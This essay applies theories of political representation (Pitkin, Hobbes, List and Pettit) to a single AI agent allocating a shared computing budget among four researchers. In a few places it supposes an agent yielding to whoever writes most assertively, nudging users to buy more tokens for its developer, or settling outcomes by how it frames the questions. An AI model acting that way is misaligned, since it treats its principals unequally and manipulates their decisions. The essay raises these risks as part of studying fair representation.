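# Can one AI system legitimately act for many people? Unity and plurality in theories of representation

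## Acting for many people: the basic terms

Political representation is speaking, acting or deciding in the name of other people. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin set the terms for most later work in her book *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, her simplest definition was making someone "present again". Theorists first developed the idea for kings, parliaments and ambassadors. It is now relevant to AI systems too, because a single assistant can take instructions from a group of people who want different things.

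*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests AI agents in a scenario where four researchers, Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa, share a computing cluster. They have 92 jobs to run overnight. Together the jobs need 288 million output tokens (the pieces of text that a language model writes), but the shared budget is 100 million. In one version, a single agent receives all four people's requests and decides which jobs run. The agent is not given a ranking of the jobs. Each researcher conveys a job's importance only through its deadline and the consequences of missing it. Because much of the work can't be done by morning, the agent is also deciding whose work will be left unfinished.

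An agent in this position is a shared agent, meaning one AI system that acts for all members of a group at once. The alternative is to give each researcher a personal agent that acts only for that researcher. The people an agent acts for are its principals. The definition in *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating such systems, adds that the agent is accountable to them.

### From advice to decision

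The assistant on the cluster could advise rather than decide, drawing up a few plans and leaving the four researchers to choose. This use of AI is already common. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that company boards use AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. Bad advice does harm, but the person who receives it can refuse it.

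Speaking for someone takes more. If the assistant tells the others that Rosa can wait until Thursday, they will plan around a statement that Rosa never made. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where this happens routinely. An AI agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views, and then joins online deliberations and writes opinions in the user's name. Users need not know about most of the debates their agents enter. They can edit or withdraw anything afterwards, and a weekly email points them to one recent contribution that looks likely to misrepresent them. A remedy of this kind seems the least we owe a person whose name is on a statement, although it comes after others have read it.

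A negotiator can also make concessions. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), agents that each represented one person or simulated persona argued over how to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Across 5,947 simulated deliberations, the final budget was closer to a persona's preference when the persona had told its agent to write longer messages or to cooperate less. One human participant in a later experiment felt that the agent "was steamrolled". Someone who sends a negotiator therefore has to decide in advance what it may concede, and has an interest in how other people instruct theirs.

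Deciding for people binds them whether or not they agree with the result. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes a proxy that would cast a citizen's votes in real time, deciding for one person. According to Heminway's *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026), Zhaoyi Li's article *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) suggests that an AI agent could take a decision-making role in corporate governance, where directors decide for shareholders they may never meet.

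Each step along this scale needs more justification because people have less chance to refuse. The steps can overlap, since an adviser whose plans everyone adopts without reading them is in effect deciding for them.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, put the deciding case into a formula. An assistant with *N* users picks the action *a* that gives the largest value of

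*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*)

where *U*ᵢ(*a*) measures how well the action serves user *i* and *w*ᵢ is the priority that user *i* gets. Hard rules limit the choice: the assistant may not serve a junior user at the expense of a conflicting request from a senior one, and it may not pass private information to people without permission to see it. The weights come from outside the formula. Once somebody has set them, the rest is calculation, but the right to set them is exactly what is in dispute among people who disagree. Leaving them out does not make the problem go away. Developers train most models on the requests of one user at a time, as Yang and colleagues point out, so the models lack an explicit rule for arbitration and may favour whoever writes most assertively. On the cluster, Viktor could gain tokens by sounding urgent, and nobody would have chosen that rule.

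### Four kinds of representation

Pitkin distinguished four views of what makes someone a representative, and each comes with its own test.

Formal representation concerns the arrangements that come before and after a representative's actions. Authorisation is the act by which people give someone the right to act in their name. Accountability is the representative's duty to answer to them, backed by their power to sanction or remove it. A member of parliament who won a fair election and must face another is a formal representative, even if she does the job poorly. The cluster's assistant would be one if the four researchers had agreed to let it divide the budget and could overrule or replace it the next day. General-purpose chatbots fit this view badly. According to *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026), training for helpfulness makes a system responsive to any user "without being accountable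 to any specific institutional purpose". The political theorist Jane Mansbridge separates two meanings of accountability: giving an account of one's reasons and facing sanctions for wrongdoing. A language model can give reasons at any length, but it is much less clear what it would mean to sanction one.

Descriptive representation means resembling the people represented. An assembly in which women hold half the seats represents the population descriptively in that respect. The political theorist Anne Phillips argues that such likeness brings overlooked interests onto the agenda. Pitkin objected that voters should choose representatives for what they do, and that a theory built on likeness has no room for accountability. The descriptive idea is popular in AI, perhaps because researchers can measure resemblance. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) asks whether a model can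 reconstruct a political party's collective position from its records and its members' scattered views without flattening the party's internal diversity. A model that did this perfectly would resemble the party, including its internal disagreements, but would still have no permission to act for it.

Symbolic representation depends on what the representative means to people. A monarch without political power can stand for a country to the extent that its people accept the monarch in that role. Similarly, a city could give its chatbot a local name and dialect and present it as the voice of the city. If residents accepted it in that role, the chatbot would succeed as a symbol even if it only answered questions about parking.

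Substantive representation concerns how a representative acts. Pitkin's own definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is substantive in that it requires a representative to serve other people's interests and stay open to what they want. A lawyer who wins a client a good settlement, and explains the offer before accepting it, represents the client in this sense. An assistant on the cluster would represent the researchers in the same sense if it protected each one's most important work and changed course when one of them objected.

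On the substantive view, a representative need not imitate the person represented. Pitkin gives the example of someone who attends a financial conference in place of Jones, who is hopeless with figures. Jones would have panicked and probably chosen badly, but the stand-in has no duty to do the same. Low and colleagues cite earlier work by Jarrett and colleagues (2025), who define faithful digital representation as reaching the same collective outcome that the person would have reached. An agent that met this definition would reproduce Jones's mistake.

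Imitation makes even less sense when a representative acts for many people, since nobody can deliberate the way several hundred thousand people do. In a passage quoted by Mises Wire, Pitkin writes that the political representative "acts for a group of people without a single interest", most of whom have no explicit will on political questions. Pitkin concluded that political representation belongs to a whole system. *Political Representation*, an article in *Raisons politiques* drawn from the book, describes the national interest as emerging from the interaction of local representatives. If that is right, testing an AI system alone cannot establish that it represents a people, because representation also depends on the institutions around it.

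In many disputes about AI representatives, each side applies a different one of these tests. An engineer can be right that a model matches a population's opinions, and a critic can also be right to reply that nobody elected it.

### Delegates and trustees

A second distinction concerns how far a representative should defer to the people represented. A delegate follows their expressed preferences, while a trustee follows its own judgment of what is best. Theorists usually associate the delegate with James Madison and the trustee with Edmund Burke, who told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies the distinction to language models that make decisions or recommendations on people's behalf.

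Suppose Omar asks for a job to run tonight and the assistant detects that its input file is probably corrupt. A delegate would run the job anyway, while a trustee would hold it back and give the tokens to Rosa. Pitkin thought both sides of this old debate were partly right, because the representative must really act and yet the represented must in some sense act through the representative. She therefore took a serious and lasting conflict between them as a sign that representation has failed.

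The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld objects that the labels "delegate" and "trustee" combine three separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these as whether the representative aims at the good of all or of a part, whose judgment it relies on, and how responsive it is to sanctions. A personal agent that uses its own judgment to pursue Rosa's interests is partial like a delegate and independent like a trustee. A shared agent cannot be the delegate of both Omar and Rosa once they give it incompatible instructions. It has to judge between them or apply a rule that somebody else supplied.

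### What unity can mean

People who credit a representative with uniting a group may have any of three things in mind. The group may have one representative, in that a single person or system acts for everybody. It may have one will, in that its members actually want the same thing. Or it may reach one binding decision, which counts as the group's own and holds even for members who opposed it. Philosophers call this last property unity of action. The three often travel together in political speech. Thomas Fossen observes in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* that a government which purports to represent the will of the people also portrays that people as a unity. The portrait may be wrong. In practice the three kinds of unity come apart easily:

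| Case | One representative | One will | One binding decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours who all want their street repaired but have no association | No | Yes | No |
| An envoy who reports a village's majority and minority views to a ministry | Yes | No | No |
| The cluster's shared agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| The personal agents of Anthis and colleagues, dividing one budget | No | No | Yes, within the exercise |
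| The platform of Low and colleagues | No | Not necessarily | No, only a statement open to revision |
| Four personal agents on the cluster with nobody in charge | No | No | No |

The shared agent produces a single allocation every night, but that isn't evidence that the researchers agree about anything. Similarly, the platform of Low and colleagues publishes one "consensus statement" per debate, which a reader could easily mistake for a common will, although a voting rule selects it from the agents' rankings. With four personal agents and nobody in charge, the problem is instead how to reach a single decision. If two of them disagree, according to *MPAC*, no person or higher-level agent has the authority simply to decide.

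### What plurality can mean

Plurality means that the people being represented differ from one another and are entitled to. They differ in at least three ways, which call for different remedies. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young similarly distinguished people's interests, opinions and perspectives.

Conflicts of interest are the easiest to see. Nadia and Viktor both need tokens and there are too few, so a larger budget would end the conflict. Reasonable disagreement is about values and priorities, and it can continue even when resources are plentiful. Omar may think promised deadlines should come first, while Rosa thinks the most important science should. Neither is confused or selfish, and having more tokens would not settle which of them is right.

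Differences of social standpoint are harder to notice from outside, because they affect which questions anyone thinks to raise. Some of the group dinners in the tests by Paliskara and colleagues include a person who has to eat early because of a medication schedule. For everyone else, the hour of the meal is a matter of convenience. An assistant can weigh that person's request fairly once it has heard it, but this doesn't help if nobody asked. Young warned about representatives who share an identity with their group. A Latino representative, for example, may end up speaking for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. Young thought this difficulty arises whenever one person represents many.

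### Right, skill and approval

Legitimacy here means the right to act or decide for others, which is different from competence. A brilliant surgeon has no right to operate on a patient who has refused. Similarly, even if an assistant got the most valuable work possible out of the cluster, Viktor would still be entitled to ask who put it in charge. Arguments based only on good results tend to justify more than their proponents intend. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, examines an argument for replacing general parliaments with single-issue legislatures and concludes that the argument, if it succeeded, could also support decision-making by advanced AI.

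Legitimacy is also different from popularity. A mayor whom most residents dislike keeps the right to sign the budget until the term ends. The experiments mostly measure approval. Anthis and colleagues had 746 people in the United States take part in three ways of setting a budget. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 for sending a personal agent, and 6.1 for a single AI system that interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Participants also rated the single system as the least fair. These results are useful evidence about acceptance but weak evidence about legitimacy. The other parties in each process were simulated, so no living person lost anything when a participant got their way. People with more experience of AI were also happier with all three processes, but users' familiarity with a system doesn't give it a right to decide.

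Legitimacy is a right over particular people, so it matters who they are. For Thomas Hobbes, an author is a person who owns, and so is bound by, what another says or does in their name. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests a decision affects, whether or not they authorised whoever makes it. Another test by Paliskara and colleagues shows that a stakeholder need not be an author. In it, AI agents book an urgent patient into a full clinic by moving another patient's routine appointment. The patient who loses the slot gave no agent any instruction. The researchers counted a booking as a success only if that patient also got a new appointment, which protects the patient's interests without making them an author.

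Theorists disagree about which stakeholders should also have a say. Beckman and Rosenberg (2022), in *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the two usual tests. The all-affected principle includes everyone a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle includes everyone subject to it. A shared agent with a few users and wide effects could satisfy everyone who authorized it and still fail both tests.

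Theories of representation offer five answers to how one actor can act for many. Hobbes held that a multitude becomes one when each of its members authorises the same representative. Theorists of aggregation look for a rule that combines individual judgments into one collective will. Others hold that a representative may act for people who disagree, but only on terms they can all accept. Defenders of assemblies hold that a plural people needs a body of many representatives, in which its differences remain present. Theorists of representative claims argue that would-be representatives help create the groups they speak for.

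For AI systems, these answers differ on three questions. Who authorises the system, and who is accountable for what it does? Does one model represent the range of views it speaks for? Does a group do better with one shared agent or with an agent for each person?

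## Authorisation: a single representative makes the many one

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes set out to explain how people who disagree about almost everything can still act as one. The book appeared after years of civil war in England, which Hobbes blamed on the belief that king and parliament shared power. His solution requires people to agree only on who will act for them, so it is the most direct defence of a shared agent whose users disagree.

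### Authors and actors

Chapter 16 of the book, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, defines a person by words and actions. A natural person speaks and acts on his own account, while an artificial person speaks and acts for somebody or something else. Hobbes borrowed the vocabulary from the theatre, where *persona* meant the mask an actor wore. He thought it fitted courtrooms equally well, because an attorney speaks for a client as an actor speaks for a character.

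Hobbes calls an artificial person an actor if the person it represents, the author, has given it permission to act. Authority is the right to do an action, and people own such rights much as they own goods, so they can license somebody else to use them. A promise the actor makes within the licence binds the author as if the author had made it. If Rosa authorises an agent to buy computing time and it signs for a thousand hours, Rosa owes the money.

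Skinner (1999), in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, traces this idea to Roman law, under which the owner of a ship or shop was bound by what an appointed captain or manager did. Skinner also answers an objection from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who says that when a master orders a servant to give money to a stranger, only the servant acts. Skinner replies that Hobbes needs only the weaker claim that the master must take responsibility for the payment as if he had made it. This weaker claim is also useful for machines, because it lets us ask who must take responsibility for an AI agent's purchase without first settling whether the agent really "acted".

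The same rules protect people from representatives they never appointed. Nobody is bound by an agreement unless he is its author, and an actor who only pretends to have authority binds himself alone. Anyone who deals with a representative without knowing the extent of its authority does so at his own risk. If a seller let Rosa's agent order ten times its limit without asking what the limit was, he could not charge Rosa for the order.

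Hobbes then extends the theory to things and people that cannot authorise anybody. A church, a hospital or a bridge can have a rector, master or overseer who acts in its name, for instance to get it repaired. The overseer of a bridge gets this authority from its owners or governors, since the bridge cannot give any. Guardians act for children and for people who have lost the use of reason. These people become authors of what the guardian did only if they later gain or recover their reason and judge it reasonable. Pagan gods also held property through officers whom the state appointed. Hobbes adds that all these arrangements depend on an existing government, since without one nobody has the legal standing to appoint a representative.

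### How a multitude becomes one person

For Hobbes, a crowd becomes one person only when a single representative acts for all its members, with the consent of each. He writes that "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented" makes it one, so the members can go on disagreeing. Each member separately authorises the representative and owns what it does. The four researchers on the cluster would therefore each be the full author of every night's allocation, including the nights that went badly for them.

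Members who give their representative authority "without stint" own everything the representative does. If they limit that authority, they own only the actions it covers. If the researchers authorised the assistant only to schedule tonight's jobs, and it deleted Viktor's old data to make room, the deletion would count as the assistant's act alone.

Chapter 17 uses these ideas to explain how a state is formed. Hobbes argues that people who each follow their own judgment get in one another's way, even when they face a common enemy. Promises do not help much, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Following one leader for a single battle is not enough either, since the allies will quarrel again afterwards. Bees and ants can live together without a government, Hobbes says, because their common good is the same as their private good, but humans compete for honour and think themselves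 wiser than whoever is in charge.

The only remedy Hobbes sees is for everyone to appoint one man or one assembly to bear their person, as if each said to every other: I authorise this man and give up to him my right to govern myself, on condition that you do the same. Hobbes insists that this is more than agreement, because it creates a real unity of them all in one person, which he calls the commonwealth. Whoever bears that person is the sovereign.

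Subjects make the promise to one another, and the sovereign makes none, so the sovereign cannot break one. Subjects give up a right as well as lending it. On Skinner's reading, any authorisation in Hobbes brings two duties: to take responsibility for the representative's actions and not to interfere with them. A modern client who hires a lawyer accepts the first duty but keeps the right to dismiss the lawyer halfway through the case.

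### Whom the sovereign represents

Hobbes sometimes says that the sovereign represents the subjects, but he also says that the sovereign bears the person of the commonwealth, which sounds like something separate from the people in it. Scholars have disagreed for decades about which he meant.

Skinner argues that the sovereign represents the state. Hobbes's later works, including *De Homine* (1658), use the term "artificial person" for whoever or whatever is represented. Some, like Rosa, can appoint their own representatives. Others, like the bridge, can speak and act only through representatives whom somebody else appoints, and Skinner calls these purely artificial persons. The state is one of them, so the laws the sovereign makes are the state's, and the sovereign merely holds an office, with a duty to keep the people safe and contented.

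The political theorist David Runciman replied that the state is a person by fiction. He and Skinner differ partly over which things count as fictional. Skinner counts stage characters such as Agamemnon as fictional but thinks that an overseer's acts can "truly" belong to a bridge. According to Fleming's *Reply to Critics*, Runciman groups bridges, idols and the state together as things represented by fiction. Fleming accepts this conclusion but thinks Runciman reached it inconsistently, by holding both that all persons are representatives and that the state is a person which represents nobody.

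Fleming's own solution is that Hobbes used "person" to mean both an actor and a character. In *The two faces of personhood*, his example is an estate agent, who is a person in the first sense, and her client, who is a person in the second. *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash* applies the distinction to the state, which it compares to Robin Hood, a made-up character whose part somebody has to play. This gives political representation three sides. Subjects authorise representatives, the representatives act in the name of the state, and the state passes the benefits and burdens back to its subjects. Treaties outlast the governments that sign them because the obligation belongs to the state, as the character, and remains when the actor changes.

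Runciman and Fleming's reading of Hobbes is contested. Hobbes says nobody can personate a bridge before there is a government, so it is hard to see how the bridge could be a model for creating one. *Leviathan Inc* (2021) also argues that readers who think personation by fiction creates the commonwealth misunderstand the theory.

The distinction between actor and character is useful for AI even if Hobbes did not keep to it consistently. Suppose the shared agent signs a contract for extra tokens in the research group's name. If it represents four individuals, each of them is an author of the debt, and a researcher who joins next month owes nothing. If it plays the part of the group, the group owes the money and must decide how to share the cost among whoever is a member when the bill arrives. Replacing the agent with a newer model would not cancel the debt. People who set up a shared agent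 would do well to decide which they intend before it signs anything.

### How an assembly can have one voice

Hobbes allows the representative to be an assembly, and *The Problem of the Unity of the Representative Assembly In Hobbes's Leviathan* explains why this is a puzzle. Hobbes seems committed to three claims: only a unified representer can unify a multitude, an assembly can represent a multitude, and an assembly is itself a multitude of people with different opinions. Together they imply that a parliament needs its own representative before it can act as one. If that representative is another assembly, it needs a representative too, and so on until we reach a single human being. But if the parliament can speak only through this one person, then it is really this person, not the parliament, who represents the country.

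Hobbes says that the voice of the greater number counts as the voice of all, because opposing votes cancel and the surplus remains. The article argues that a majority opinion cannot be enough to make a group into one person. If it were, every crowd would already be one person and would not need a representative.

It gives the example of twelve friends who go out to buy honey. Seven prefer clover honey and five prefer mesquite, and we would say that the group prefers clover. If we also count the beekeeper, who wants to sell mesquite, a majority of the thirteen still prefers clover, but nobody would say that the thirteen form a group with that preference. The twelve friends had agreed, at least implicitly, to go by majority, but the beekeeper had not.

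According to the article, the assembly's representer is its decision procedure. This works only if every member authorises both the procedure and the people who supply its inputs. Only judgments about the question being decided count as inputs, and the same inputs must always produce the same result. The members must learn the result and commit to treating it as the assembly's will and carrying it out. Such a procedure makes the parliament one, so that it can in turn make the country one.

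This is a reconstruction because, as Skinner points out, Hobbes never explains how an assembly comes to represent the state. But Hobbes did see that an assembly with an even number of members will often tie and be unable to speak, unless the question has a natural default, as in a trial where an equal vote acquits. He also thought that a body in which every member has a veto was no representative at all. The four researchers could easily split two against two over whose job to cut, so they would need a tiebreaker before the first night.

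### The Hobbesian case for a shared agent

Chapter 19, *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, compares monarchy with government by assembly, and nearly all its arguments for monarchy seem to apply at least as well to a shared AI agent.

Four personal agents without a common authority would be like Hobbes's multitude, and any deal they struck would last only as long as it suited them all. A shared agent can end their disputes by deciding. It also cannot disagree with itself out of envy or interest, as an assembly can, even to the point of civil war. Nor do its decisions depend on who turns up, while a few absences can lead an assembly to reverse today what it settled yesterday.

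A monarch can also take advice from anyone, at any time and in private, while an assembly hears mainly from its own members, in long speeches that stir people up more than they inform them. An AI system could interview each researcher separately, for as long as the researcher liked. It could do the same with a hundred thousand residents of a city, and so take more advice than any king could have.

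Hobbes's main worry about representatives was private interest. Whoever represents the people is also a private individual, with family and friends to look after, and usually puts his private interest first when it conflicts with the public interest. He thought assemblies have more relatives and favourites to enrich than monarchs do. The shared agent has no children to promote or estate to enlarge. It also does not grow old, so succession, which Hobbes considered the greatest difficulty in a monarchy, arises less often.

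A defender of the shared agent could add that the members don't have to share any values. They only have to prefer one decision to an ongoing dispute, which is a modest requirement for people whose work far exceeds their budget.

We find this case fairly persuasive about the problems of having nobody in charge, but less so about private interest. Hobbes claimed that a monarch's private interest is the same as the public's, because no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor. The shared agent has no fortune and loses nothing when the researchers do badly. This removes a temptation, but it also removes the incentive that Hobbes was relying on, so whether the agent serves the researchers well depends on how somebody built and instructed it.

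### Whether a thing can personate people

Hobbes gives examples of inanimate things being represented, such as a bridge by its overseer, but none of an inanimate thing representing anyone. A representative has to be able to speak or act, and for Hobbes voluntary action comes from a will, which he defines as the last appetite before acting. It is unclear whether an AI system has anything he would have called an appetite.

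The article on assemblies suggests a way around this problem. It quotes an appendix to *Leviathan* in which Hobbes says that *persona* can signify "any individual thing whatever" that acts, by its own will or another's. On this definition, a voting procedure can be an artificial person because the voters supply the appetites it lacks. A coffee machine can't be one, because its making the coffee is not a separate act from the person's pressing the button.

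A shared agent could qualify in the same way if it worked like a vote, collecting the researchers' judgments about which jobs matter, applying a rule that all four had approved, and telling them the result. But the agent in the cluster experiment judges urgency for itself, by a process that none of the four has approved or could write down. It may also give a different allocation if someone asks it twice, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Viktor could keep asking until he liked the answer, which is one of the abuses the requirement of identical results is meant to prevent. A technician can switch off the randomness, but the rule would still be hidden inside the model.

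Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, groups AIs with corporations and states as things to which people have given control of their lives. Engelsberg Ideas' *Leviathan 2.0*, a review of the book, describes states and corporations as in effect robots, and quotes Runciman on Hobbes's word for such a machine, "automaton", meaning something "made not born". Profile Books' summary of *The Handover* adds that these artificial entities can do far more than any individual and need never die. If the comparison is right, people have lived under artificial decision-makers for centuries, and a shared agent is less new than it looks.

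Runciman, as quoted in the Kirkus review of *The Handover*, says that corporations and states are "both like and unlike AIs". One difference is that, on his reading of Hobbes, the state is a fiction that acts only through its representatives, and so far those representatives have been human. In Fleming's terms, the state is a character, while the shared agent is supposed to be an actor. The history of states shows that people can live with an artificial character, but it does not show that an artificial actor can play the part, because every ministry so far has had officials whom citizens could question, persuade or prosecute.

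The lack of a human actor also makes debts hard to collect. In Chapter 22, *Of Systems Subject, Political, and Private*, Hobbes says that a representative who borrows from an outsider must repay the loan from the common funds or, if there are none, from his own estate. An AI agent has no estate. If the assistant bought tokens without authority, the debt would be the assistant's, the researchers would owe nothing, and the seller would collect nothing. For Hobbes's rule to protect anyone, a person or organisation with assets has to stand behind the agent. In Chapter 16, Hobbes calls someone in this role a surety, a conditional author who undertakes to perform what another has promised if the other fails to do so.

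### Who has given consent

Hobbes requires the consent of every member, which four researchers could give but a city's residents in practice could not. He deals with this problem in chapter 18 by arguing that anyone who joins the meeting that chooses a sovereign has tacitly promised to accept the majority's choice. Those who stayed away must also submit or remain in a state of war, where anyone may kill them without injustice. Hobbes saw no difficulty in this because, as Skinner notes, he thought that people who authorise under coercion still authorise. Few readers today would agree. Fleming drops the requirement of unanimity and starts from the idea that authorisation needs an authentic expression of the agent's will.

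A company that treats the use of its software as acceptance of its terms relies on a similar tacit promise, although refusing is usually much less dangerous. If the institute that owns the cluster installs the assistant and Viktor cannot do his job without it, his clicking "accept" is weak evidence that he authorised anything. It would be more accurate to say that the institute authorised the assistant.

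In chapter 22 of Leviathan, Hobbes discusses towns, colleges, trading companies and other bodies inside a state. Their representatives always have limited power. The limits are set out in written letters that the members can read, and the law fills any gaps. When a single representative goes beyond the letters, the act is his own. If the representative is an assembly, a member can avoid liability for the others' decisions by protesting openly and having the dissent recorded. A member who feels wronged by the body can complain to a judge outside it. Hobbes also says that no such body can have an absolute representative unless the sovereign plainly releases it from obedience. By these rules, a shared agent in a laboratory, company or city could hold only limited authority. Hobbes's argument for unlimited authority would apply only to an AI system that governed a whole state.

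In the same chapter, Hobbes argues that a single agent is not always best. Merchants who form a trading company each risk their own money for their own gain, so he concludes that their best representative is an assembly that every member may attend. The researchers resemble these merchants, since each wants to finish their own jobs. But Hobbes also observes that people who cannot be present prefer a single manager, just as the owner of a great estate would rather trust one servant than a committee. This suggests that the four researchers should set the priorities together in the afternoon and leave the assistant to apply them overnight, when they are asleep and a job may fail.

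### The developer as guardian

An agent without private interests may still serve those of its developer, which chooses its training, can change the model later, and earns money from its use. A developer that sells tokens, for example, gains when the assistant keeps finding reasons for the group to buy more. This could happen without anyone intending it, if the developer kept the versions of the model after which customers spent more.

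Hobbes discusses the very similar case of a king who inherits the throne as an infant, so that someone else must use the king's power in his name. If the previous king made no arrangement, Hobbes says, the guardian should be the person with the most interest in preserving the child's authority and the least to gain from the child's death or decline. To hand the infant to people who would profit from harming him "is not tuition, but treachery". The parallel is imperfect because the infant can dismiss the guardian once he grows up, and the assistant never reaches that stage, which if anything makes the choice of guardian more important.

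By this test a developer is a doubtful guardian when it also sells what the agent buys, or when one of the agent's users is a much larger customer than the others. An institute that runs the model on its own machines, and gains nothing from any particular researcher's success, would be a better guardian, and a cooperative that the researchers own might be too. Both would still have interests of their own. The institute's director, for example, may have a favourite project, and the agent would pursue it without the embarrassment a human scheduler might feel.

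Flattery can also take a new form when the representative is a language model. Hobbes admits that a monarch may ruin one subject to enrich a favourite, and says that assemblies are no safer, because orators lead them astray. A language model has no favourites in the ordinary sense, but assertive users may have an advantage with it that is similar to an orator's influence over an assembly. The members could not expect to notice this advantage from any single night's allocation.

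### Taking the authority back

Fleming thinks that Hobbes's account of representation survives without his account of authority, which Fleming considers implausible because it requires authorisation to be unanimous, unlimited and irrevocable. Irrevocability has the most serious consequences for a shared agent. Hobbes says that subjects cannot depose the sovereign. He also says that subjects who complain of injury by the sovereign are complaining of something they did themselves, and that nobody can injure himself. If the researchers authorised their agent on these terms, Omar would remain an author of every allocation, with no ground for complaint and no way to correct the next one. The agent's long life, which looked like an advantage over kings, would then let its mistakes continue for longer.

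Hobbes went this far because he thought that if subjects could accuse the sovereign of breaking the terms, there would be no judge to settle the dispute and they would return to fighting. This is a serious argument about states, but it has little force in a research group, where an employer or a court can decide whether the assistant exceeded its instructions. Hobbes himself provides for outside judges in such cases.

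His deeper objection was that a people is one only through its sovereign, so without the sovereign there are only discontented individuals and no people to depose him. The account of assemblies as united by a procedure offers a reply. The researchers can agree in advance on a second procedure, such as a majority vote with a tiebreaker, that operates independently of the assistant and has the power to limit or remove it. Letting individuals withdraw is riskier, since Viktor could threaten every night to leave unless his jobs ran first, and such a veto would bring back the paralysis Hobbes feared. A vote at the end of each month would avoid this, provided somebody in the group still knew how to schedule the jobs by hand.

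## Aggregation: many judgments combined into one will

Hobbes asked people to agree on a representative and let them disagree about everything else. His majority rule for assemblies suggests a second way to unify a group. If a procedure can combine the members' judgments into a single set, the group has a view of its own, and its representative can act on that view rather than use its own discretion. Viktor complained that the shared assistant ranks jobs by a process nobody approved, and he would have less to complain about if the ranking came from the researchers' own opinions. But the obvious procedures can produce a view that no sensible person could hold.

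### The discursive dilemma

Suppose Rosa is away, and Nadia, Viktor and Omar have to decide whether to shut the cluster down for the night. Nadia thinks the cooling system is failing and that, if it is, they must shut down. Viktor agrees that the cooling is failing but thinks the machines can survive one night. Omar would shut down if the cooling were failing, but he has looked at the readings and thinks it is fine. Let *p* stand for "the cooling is failing" and *q* for "the cluster must shut down tonight".

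| | *p* | If *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Viktor | Yes | No | No |
| Omar | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three people is consistent, but the majority judgments are not. A majority accepts that the cooling is failing, and a majority accepts that a failing system requires a shutdown, but a majority also rejects the shutdown. An assistant told to follow the group's judgments could justify either decision.

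Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, where the verdict can depend on whether the judges vote on the verdict itself or on the legal issues behind it. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) argue that it can arise in any group that tries to give reasons for its decisions, and they call it the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three people who own the company they work for are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and they can bear the loss. Each of them doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so a vote on the conditions would commit them to a sacrifice that none of them wants.

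The judgments can be made at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A shared agent that took instructions every night would build up such commitments much faster than a party does, and its users would rarely look at them all together.

### An impossibility theorem and the ways around it

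List and Pettit proved that a more sophisticated voting rule does not remove the problem. They require the group's judgments to be complete, meaning that for every proposition on the agenda the group accepts either it or its negation; consistent, meaning that the group never accepts both; and deductively closed, meaning that the group accepts any proposition on the agenda that follows from others it accepts.

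The procedure itself has to meet three further conditions:

- **Universal domain:** it works for every combination of judgments that rational members might hold.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

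No procedure satisfies all of these if the group has at least two members and its agenda includes two independent propositions and their combination.

List and Pettit's proof uses the combination "*p* and *q*", but the same reasoning applies to the shutdown case, where exactly two members support each of the statements *p*, "if *p* then *q*", and not-*q*. Anonymity and systematicity together require equal treatment for statements with equal support, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction. If the group rejects them, completeness requires it to accept their opposites, including the denial of "if *p* then *q*". In standard logic, that denial means that *p* is true and *q* is false, which contradicts the other two opposites. In a group with an even number of members, a tie gives a statement and its negation the same support, so the group must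 either accept both, which is inconsistent, or reject both, which violates completeness.

A group that has to act must therefore give something up, and most of the options make it less responsive to its members.

| Condition the group gives up | How it decides | Result for the cluster | Cost in responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Members discuss until their views fit on a single left-to-right scale, then vote | No decision until somebody changes their mind | The procedure cannot handle some of the disagreements people actually have |
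| Anonymity | One person's judgments become the group's | Shutdown, if that person is Nadia | The other members' judgments count for nothing |
| Systematicity | Members vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion | Shutdown | The group overrules the majority on the conclusion |
| Completeness | The group accepts only what a large enough majority supports | No judgment on any of the three questions | Members may get no decision when they need one |

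For three propositions, the safe threshold in the last row is anything above two thirds, which in a group of three means unanimity. A group could also give up consistency or deductive closure, but List and Pettit think the resulting judgments would be too irrational to guide action.

The third option, the premise-driven approach, is the most attractive for a group that must explain itself. If the institute asks why the cluster was down, the researchers can point to two judgments that most of them share. But the approach produces a shutdown that only Nadia wanted. It also requires agreement about which propositions are the premises. Viktor could instead start from the majority against shutting down and infer that one of the other two majorities must be wrong. Whoever frames the questions therefore has considerable power, and an assistant that broke decisions into premises for its users could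 settle the outcome without changing anyone's vote.

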